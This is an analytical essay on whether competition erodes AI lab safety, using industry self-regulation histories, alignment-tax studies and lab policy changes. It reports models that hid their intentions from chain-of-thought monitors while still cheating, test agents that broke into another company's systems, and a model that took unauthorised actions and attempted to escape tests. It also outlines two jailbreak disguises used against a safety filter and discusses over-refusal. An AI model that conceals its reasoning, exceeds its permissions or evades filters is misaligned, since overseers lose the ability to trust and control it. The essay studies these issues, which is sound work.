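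The American chemical industry faced a similar crisis after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public sees as dangerous or untrustworthy.

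Responsible Care had over 100 management practices but no targets for results. A company that had promised to reduce waste could meet that promise by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves every year, and no outsider had to check. By the time King and Lenox studied it, the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

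King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. They weighted the chemicals by how poisonous they were, estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and tracked which factories improved against that standard. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the sample covered 1,500 chemical companies (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that joining raised a company's toxic releases by about 16% relative to similar factories outside the programme.

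The study used figures on routine pollution, which hardly measure accidents and emergency planning, though Responsible Care covered those too. Non-members may also have cleaned up because of public anger over Bhopal, so the comparison shows only the added effect of membership. Still, it's hard to explain why members would do worse unless some of them joined for the reputation. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, because outsiders can't tell which companies are careful when all of them can claim membership.

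The association later began to require outside certification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He thinks effective self-regulation needs outside pressure, such as the threat of a law, and impartial checks on who complies.

### AI in aircraft

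In 2020, Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studied whether there was a race to the bottom in aviation, where manufacturers and airlines compete hard and AI could save them money. His report, summarised by Gupta (2020) in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, found that companies were cautious. They were trying AI first in tasks where a mistake wouldn't cause a crash, such as predicting when parts would need maintenance, and were slow to use it in flight controls. Hunt attributed this partly to the industry's long-standing culture of putting safety first, but also to strict certification and the difficulty of proving that a machine-learning system is safe under rules written for ordinary software.

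A company gains nothing by finishing a system early if a regulator won't certify it, so Hunt's result shows more about certification than about competition. The aviation industry also learns from small failures. Anyone working in the American system can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, as the University of North Dakota's *What the AI Industry Could Learn from Airlines on Safety* (2025) explains, and analysts search the reports for patterns. A passenger's risk of dying on an American airline is now below 1 in 98 million.

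Boeing's 737 MAX is the obvious counterexample. Boeing designed it hurriedly to compete with a new Airbus, and wanted airlines to be able to switch to it without expensive training. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. New software that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The regulator had left much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. Competition can therefore reduce safety even in aviation when oversight weakens, though the accidents cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

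### When costly safety spreads

The cases differ in who gets hurt, whether investigators can trace an accident to its cause, whether one firm's accident damages the others, and whether anyone can shut out a firm that cheats. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Case | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Can people trace accidents? | Does one accident hurt all firms? | Can anyone exclude cheats? | Adoption without a mandate |
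|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes on passenger trains | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, other railways | Nearly complete |
| Couplers on freight trains | No, workers do | Yes | Hardly | Not until most cars had them | About a fifth of cars by 1892 |
| Steamboat boilers | Yes, with crew and owner | Usually | Partly | No | Gradual improvement |
| Seat belts and airbags | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Slow |
| INPO | No, neighbours do | Yes | Strongly | Yes, insurers and the regulator | All operators |
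| Responsible Care | No, neighbours do | Sometimes | Strongly | In theory | All members, on paper |

Seat belts protected the buyer, but that wasn't enough to spread them, because buyers in 1956 couldn't compare the protection they were paying for. A shared reputation wasn't enough for the chemical companies. They had as much reason as the nuclear operators to fear one another's accidents, but they couldn't tell which members were careless and weren't willing to expel them. In the two most complete successes, passenger brakes and INPO, somebody could refuse to deal with a firm that left the precaution out. Six cases can't prove a rule, and both successes also had commercial benefits.

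These cases give little support to the strong claim, since firms in several industries adopted costly safety equipment before they had to and continued to compete. The freight railways are good evidence for something close to the weak claim. They had workers couple cars by hand for years after automatic couplers were available, partly because no railway could get the full benefit by adopting them alone. But accidents cost the railways little, so a monopoly would have been tempted to wait too, and competition explains only part of the delay.

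Some harms from AI fall on a lab's customers, and others fall on third parties. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer suffers the damage and can change supplier, so labs will probably fix that kind of fault without a law. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, the victims can't protect themselves by changing supplier, much like the brakemen or people living near a chemical plant.

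Tracing an accident to its cause could be easier for a lab than for most industries, because a lab can record everything its models do for customers. But the lab controls those records, and nobody has them when a criminal runs a downloaded model on private computers. Even with full records, investigators may not be able to tell whether a test the lab skipped would have found the fault, whereas the cause was obvious when a link-and-pin coupler crushed a railway worker's hand.

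A catastrophe at one lab would probably hurt all of them, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator, because governments would restrict the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that this shared risk also invites free riding, since a firm can let others pay to protect the industry's reputation. Smaller accidents may send customers to rivals. Labs therefore have some reason to police one another to prevent disasters, but much less to prevent ordinary carelessness.

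AI labs are weakest on excluding cheats. A railway needed other railways to accept its cars, whereas an AI lab needs nothing from its competitors. A lab expelled from a safety club of leading labs would keep its chips, staff and customers, and labs abroad might never join the club. Cloud companies, insurers, large buyers and governments could do what the railway inspectors did, by refusing to supply, insure, buy from or license a lab that omits a precaution. Without such backing, an AI safety body would look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care than the nuclear industry's INPO.

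## What safety methods cost AI labs and whether buyers pay for them

Researchers have now measured the drawbacks of several AI safety methods, much as Haines put a price on the railways' couplers in 1892. The drawbacks range from about 1% more computing to the loss of nearly half a model's accuracy on hard questions. The claim that competition forces labs to drop safety holds only if the drawbacks are large and customers won't pay for safety.

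### Three kinds of alignment tax

The alignment tax, a term that Christiano made popular, is the performance a system loses by being aligned. LessWrong's wiki entry describes two extremes. If there is no loss, nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system, and if the loss is total, an aligned system is useless.

The word "tax" covers burdens that fall on different people at different times. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads it at Anthropic, described three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax means the aligned model does some task worse than the unaligned one. A development tax is what the lab spends on researchers, computing and human feedback to align the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait before the model is ready to release.

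| Tax | Who bears it | When it falls due | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Customers, through worse or dearer answers, or the lab, through lower profits | On every query | Running a filter on each answer |
| Development | The lab | Mostly once per method or model | Designing and training the filter |
| Time to deployment | The lab, and customers waiting for the model | Once per release | Testing before release |

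AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar division to compare safety proposals. It predicts that training an advanced AI to have human values would produce a capable system at a reasonable cost, but probably late.

A development tax favours large labs. If a filter costs $20 million to design, that is 2% of annual sales for a lab with sales of $1 billion and 0.2% for one with sales of $10 billion. The cost of running the filter grows with sales, so large labs have much less of an advantage there.

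Leike suggested measuring the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it needs two tries at every task instead of one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four tries at one task in ten, the three extra tries add 30%. (Leike gives 40%, because there he counts the first try as well.)

He pointed out that a lab without competitors would also dislike these taxes, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and a delay postpones income.

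### What OpenAI lost and recovered with InstructGPT

Some of the earliest measurements of how safety methods affect performance come from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022 to follow instructions. The training made the model worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training.

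Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in what *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the first thorough study of the tax. Models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The researchers' best remedy, averaging the model's weights from before and after the training, still left a slight loss.

Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of this cost would be about the same for a model ten times larger, so it should shrink as a share of the budget. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse code and data. He warned that this trend would not continue by itself, because once models do work that people struggle to judge, labs will need new methods and will have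 to build the tools for them.

Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a model of similar size without the same training, despite InstructGPT's lower test scores. In one comparison, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. For these buyers the performance tax was negative. But they were judging how well the model followed instructions, and Leike notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

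### Reasoning models and the "safety tax"

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, in which the model thinks only briefly before refusing, and SafeChain, in which it reasons at length first. They then measured the model's accuracy on three math and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

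| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but less accurate than it had been before it was trained to reason. The safety training took ten minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was trivial and nearly all of the tax was lost performance.

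The results for two other models suggest that safety and ability don't trade off at a fixed rate. With SafeChain, one model lost only a point of accuracy on a science test, while its share of harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. The other lost eight points and became no safer, with its share of harmful answers rising from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training is a separate step after reasoning training. But their method was crude, because it left reasoning problems out of the safety training, even though mixing in earlier training data had repaired most of the damage to InstructGPT. No lab could sell a reasoning model that had lost half its accuracy, so the figure shows how much damage careless safety training can do, not how much accuracy a frontier lab loses.

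Later work supports this reading. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces much of the damage to safety examples that don't resemble the model's own writing. Adapting the examples to the model raised its average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training on DirectRefusal. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, which suggests it could already identify them.

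How much a safety method reduces performance also depends on the task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026), researchers trained a model on people's preferences and tested it on three tasks. The model kept its skill at extracting information, lost about 3.5 points at producing structured data and failed badly at a routing task. An average across the tasks would be of little use to a customer who needed only one of them. With only three tasks, the researchers couldn't tell why the losses differed.

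These studies compare a model with itself before safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a training method meant to avoid the loss, counts the tax as zero if reasoning doesn't get worse. But a lab whose model reasons only as well as before still falls behind if its rivals spend the same time and chips on making their models reason better.

### A filter that became much cheaper

Anthropic has published the clearest record of how the cost of one safety method changed. The method, Constitutional Classifiers, is a filter made of separate AI models that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, works on nearly every question in a field.

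*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outsiders. Anthropic had offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical. A later version used less computing, and in a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts it cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

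The version that needed less computing still used 23.7% more than the unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations from Anthropic's website, it refused about 19 more than the unguarded model did (0.38% of the sample), an increase small enough to be chance. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public trial in which 339 people seriously tried to break the filter and one entry succeeded with a universal jailbreak.

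Attackers had found two main weaknesses. They could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and tell the model to reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. These disguises also make the model perform worse. Two of them cut its accuracy on hard science questions from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. Still, the variation suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

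Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic closed these gaps and then cut the cost.

1. They replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that reads both together, so that code words stand out. This more than halved the rate of serious successful attacks but cost about 50% more than the old filter.
2. They put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the expensive one. With newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
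3. They replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The complete system cost about one-fortieth as much as the classifier in step 1.

| | 2025 filter | Step 1 | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 50% more than the 2025 filter | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | Not measured on customers | 0.05% |
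| Serious successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The computing percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's larger models. But the fortyfold reduction compares one filter with another, so most of the saving is real. The security figures are less certain, since they are based on 13, 2 and 1 successful attacks.

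The filter became cheap to run because Anthropic spent money on research. The 2026 paper has 29 authors but doesn't give the cost of their work. In Leike's terms, the company paid a development tax once to avoid most of a performance tax on every query. Like General Electric with its refrigerators, Anthropic was a well-funded company improving a design it had already chosen. Unlike General Electric, Anthropic published its method, so a rival can now build a similar filter for much less than Anthropic spent on the research.

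### The price of readable reasoning

A developer can have another model read a reasoning model's written thoughts and flag cheating or deception. OpenAI's researchers have used the term "monitorability tax" for two different things developers give up to keep the thoughts useful for this.

*CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, examines training that rewards a model when a monitor finds nothing wrong with its chain of thought. A little of this training made models more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat. A lab that wants the chain of thought to reveal a model's intentions may therefore have to limit this training or do without it, even when more of it would improve test results.

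The other cost recurs with every query. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues trained models of different sizes, using about a hundred times as much computing for the largest as for the smallest. They gave each model different amounts of time to think and measured how well a monitor could tell what the model was doing. Their score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that gets 99% of each right scores 0.98, and one that guesses scores 0.25.

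OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A lab could therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks longer. The smaller model's reasoning would be much easier to monitor, but the lab would need more computing for each answer and lose a little capability. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept this trade-off as models take on riskier work.

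Neither publication gives a single percentage for the tax, because it varies with the models and the amount of thinking. The researchers trained each model only once, and they left out how much longer customers would wait. For a programmer who wants an answer in two seconds, the wait could matter more than the price.

OpenAI has since released many of its tests and published the results in the safety documents for several of its models. If other labs do the same, buyers will be able to compare models on this point, which car buyers in 1956 could not do with seat belts.

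### Safety research at four dollars an hour

AI may also lower the development tax. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

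The best methods reduced all ten faults and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers in the study were paid $150 an hour. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, so they cost at most about $960 per fault, plus hardware. A person who used the full eight hours allowed for one proposal would have cost $1,200. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that had human proposals, taking 6.4 hours on average.

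The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, while the humans could not. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Only a statistically clear loss of ability disqualified a method, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

Cheap research of this kind also requires a good test for the fault. Nobody yet has a test for whether an AI more capable than its developers is misleading them, so costs may fall fastest for the problems labs already understand best. For harder problems, Leike thought labs could tolerate a very large performance tax, because an AI doing safety research isn't competing for customers. If the research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

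### From extra computing to a price

Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of AI services a year and spends half of that on computing to serve customers. The 2025 filter, which adds 23.7% to this computing, would cost the lab $1.19 billion a year. If the lab passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by about 12%. The 2026 filter, which adds 1%, would cost $50 million and raise prices by 0.5%. A company that spends $1 million a year on the service would pay $118,500 more with the 2025 filter and $5,000 more with the 2026 one.

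Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers who access a model through their own software can easily switch to another. The first filter was close to that limit, and the second is far below it.

If the same lab held back a new model for six weeks, and the model would have raised sales by 30%, the lab would give up about $346 million in sales, or $173 million after computing costs. The 2025 filter costs about that much in eight weeks, and the 2026 filter in three and a half years.

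This result also depends on how close rivals are. A lab with a three-month lead would still be ahead after a six-week delay, but a lab with a one-month lead would release its model two weeks after its rival. If one customer in twenty then left for good, the lab would lose another $250 million a year after computing costs. The permanent loss might be much smaller, though, because customers who can leave easily can also switch back.

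A delay before training sets a lab back less than a delay before release if the lab's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial". Both may be right, since Amodei is thinking about the race between companies and Lifland is thinking about when dangerous AI arrives.

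### The case that competition rewards safety

Some writers think it is wrong to treat safety as a cost that labs may be unable to afford, because customers want models that behave well and labs compete to supply them.

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the race to release more capable models has also given labs strong reasons to build better alignment tools. He wrote it for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that talks to a model over many turns and tries to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse. Another model scores the conversation. Leike has called this the first alignment measure that researchers can steadily improve on.

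During 2025, as models became more capable, their misalignment scores on Petri fell sharply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress. Rinehart concludes that people discover safety by building, testing and correcting systems, an idea he takes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He adds that the trend may not last as models become much more capable.

The scores count against the belief that competition always makes models behave worse. They don't show that competition caused the improvement, which may have come from better tools or from staff who cared about the problem. Rinehart himself calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes for many of the same customers. Once developers train their models to do well on a test, a better score is weaker evidence of better behaviour outside the test.

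*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, by the software company AE Studio, uses renewable energy, which Drago cited against determinism, as a model for AI safety. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, so even people who don't care about the climate have a reason to buy them. AE Studio expects alignment to become attractive in the same way, even to people who don't care about safety. Its best example is training from human feedback, which Dafoe also discussed and which nearly every major lab now uses because it makes better products. An earlier essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, disputes the assumption that the best a lab can hope for is an alignment tax of zero.

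AE Studio lists ten methods that improved both alignment and performance. Several of them mainly help models solve mathematics problems or find the right facts. Labs would have wanted those improvements anyway, so we learn little from them about the precautions Dafoe counts as safety, which don't help a developer win. AE Studio admits that some alignment methods will always cost something and that the ten are very unlikely to be enough for AI far more capable than people. It also wants governments to subsidise neglected research, which makes sense only if the market won't pay for all of it. One reader of its essay worried that companies would claim the subsidies for ordinary product development by calling it safety.

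Amodei's "race to the top" relies more on recruits than on buyers, though he says customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. He also expects other companies to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. He thinks this race works better when the careful company leads, but admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

In response to that admission, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a lab which races to set an example pushes its rivals to race as well. He argues that this isn't worthwhile if the example isn't good enough, and he thinks Anthropic's falls well short. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruits. People who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to show that they fit in, and other companies may then overestimate how much such practices matter to recruits.

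### What the buyer doesn't notice

Customers reward safety when they can see it and it protects them, such as when an AI agent leaves their files alone. A filter against biological weapons mostly protects other people. Customers notice only the harmless questions it blocks, because they cannot tell when it has prevented an attack.

OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. More people adopted Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which had fewer restrictions. Leike offers this as a possible case of customers avoiding a performance tax, but notes that the products also differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion, for example, was free to download.

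A defender of the market can reply that some buyers have reasons to care about harm to strangers. A bank might not want its name in a report about a terrorist who used the same AI model, and a government might refuse to buy from a careless lab. But Rinehart, AE Studio and Amodei give no figures for what customers will pay for such protection. People who preferred InstructGPT wanted a more helpful model, so their choice isn't evidence of whether they would have paid to protect anyone else.

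Liability could make a lab pay for some of the harm it causes outsiders. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep it, but neither thinks it is enough alone. One gap is that a lab can expect to pay nothing for a danger it only made more likely. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* adds that companies neglect even their own interests, partly because they can picture a faster rival more easily than an accident that hasn't happened yet.

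When a precaution becomes cheap enough, it matters much less whether buyers want it. A lab that values its reputation, or has a few determined safety staff, can absorb a cost of 0.5% without charging customers for it, but couldn't easily absorb 12%. Anthropic's filter may survive even though few customers want it. The main reason is that it has become cheap and customers now rarely run into it.

### Which methods the market should keep

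If competition rewards safety in this way, labs will keep any method that improves the product, even an expensive one. Training from human feedback should last, and so should work that stops AI agents from lying to their users. On this view, unlike the determinists', labs are more likely to keep a costly method that buyers value than a cheap one that annoys them.

Labs are also likely to keep methods whose cost is falling quickly. A manager who expects a filter to become much cheaper next year has a reason to accept its cost this year. Methods that other labs publish should spread for the same reason. When a lab does weaken a filter, it will probably start by reducing refusals, since customers notice those more than a small price increase.

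Competition is most likely to make labs drop methods that only delay or restrict a model, such as long tests before release, limits on who may use it, and choosing a slower model because its reasoning is easier to read. Better engineering can shorten a test, but customers still gain nothing from the wait. As determinists would also predict, these methods should last longest where labs have slack or someone imposes them on every lab.

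This view would be less plausible if labs with close rivals kept such delays and restrictions for years, even though no authority required them and customers left because of them. It would also be less plausible if labs dropped a filter that added 1% to their costs and that customers hardly noticed, because something other than its cost or its effect on buyers would have to explain the decision.

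## What AI labs have dropped, kept and added

Labs began publishing safety promises in 2023, so there are now three years of conduct to compare with the predictions. The record has to cover both what labs wrote and what they did, because the two don't always change together. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, yet by the end of November it had interrupted or postponed training twice.

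### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training or hold the model back. The policy originally made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that in October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

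Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless. Under the February 2026 version, it starts with a lower standard and will raise it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It keeps its existing safeguards, but two of its earlier promises are now only recommendations to the whole industry: security strong enough to keep a hostile government from stealing model weights, and a full argument that it had made the risks of automated AI research acceptable.

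An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. In it, a "highly capable" model is, roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
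| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall level of safety | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay covers the situation that Amodei describes as normal, in which several companies are a few months apart and not all of them are careful. If five labs had highly capable models and only four could show that theirs were safe, Anthropic would not have to delay. The least careful lab therefore determines whether the commitment applies. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

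In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and described the change as mostly a clarification. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that sentence and the admission that the situation the company fears has not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but warmed to it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind when it had to pause, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk. Williams and Freund prefer that it dropped the promise and explained why, partly because they had never thought a real pause likely. They worry more about imitation, because eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks and some may cite Anthropic's example to weaken theirs without publishing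 the new risk reports that Anthropic offers in exchange.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to admit the change early but calls the change a broken promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks that impression hugely benefited the company by quietening critics. Mowshowitz also points out that the 2024 exception applied when a rival reached a dangerous threshold first, so that Anthropic would add little to the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic may cross the threshold first. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at an important cost.

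Anthropic has also made smaller retreats that it explained without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stronger protections, it decided that they need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from outsiders who get past a model's safeguards. In July 2026 it narrowed its promise to share unredacted risk reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Other revisions strengthened oversight. Since April 2026, the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors has been able to order outside reviews of the risk reports and reject the reviewers the company picks.

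### Missing computing power, shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI is the clearest case of a lab withholding resources from safety work. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team, co-led by Leike, working on how to control AI more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that amount and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, and Leike wrote as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Determinists would expect this kind of safety work to be cut first, because it uses chips that could otherwise train the next model. But OpenAI's leaders had also fought bitterly among themselves in late 2023, and the team may have lost its protectors as a result.

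In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI wrote a similar one into its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

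A clause that lets a lab lower its safety standards after a rival releases a risky system does no harm until a lab uses it. If only two labs existed and both had such a clause, neither could use it first, and each would have some reason to avoid triggering the other's. The danger comes from a third lab that has made no safety commitments. Once it releases a risky system, both of the others are allowed to lower their standards, even if they lose few customers to the third lab.

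The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for serious risks, down from several months in the past. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the testing blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. A week of automated testing might well find as much as months of manual work. Checking this would require comparing how many faults each method missed, and OpenAI has not published those figures.

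Labs also released models without model cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its card, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. These cases are weak evidence that competition eroded testing. A missing card may only mean that nobody had written up the tests, and writing them up costs a large company very little.

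### Two pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safeguards, as Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

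Each company also adopted precautions that outlasted its pause. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and to stop the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

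Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and each was the other's closest rival. Under the simplest version of the race argument, each should have kept training while the other stopped. But an agent that breaks into other companies' computers is a legal danger to its maker and a poor product, so part of this work would have served the companies' commercial interests. The timing also helped, because the pauses came close together and neither company fell far behind the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify.

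### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic next delayed a model, though no incident had prompted it to. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. He wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He may postpone pretraining again if progress by January is unsatisfactory, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

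Amodei announced two further restraints. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This wait is a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

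The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week delay, because the delay happens once while the wait recurs after every new model. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

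In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but by Gould and Bostock's estimate even a 60-day wait would add only about four months. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so it isn't independent confirmation.

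Critics think the whole package is too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he would rather see AI research stop as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei believes that companies can make the risk very small by building carefully at a somewhat slower pace. People's view of the package will therefore depend on how hard they think the safety problem is.

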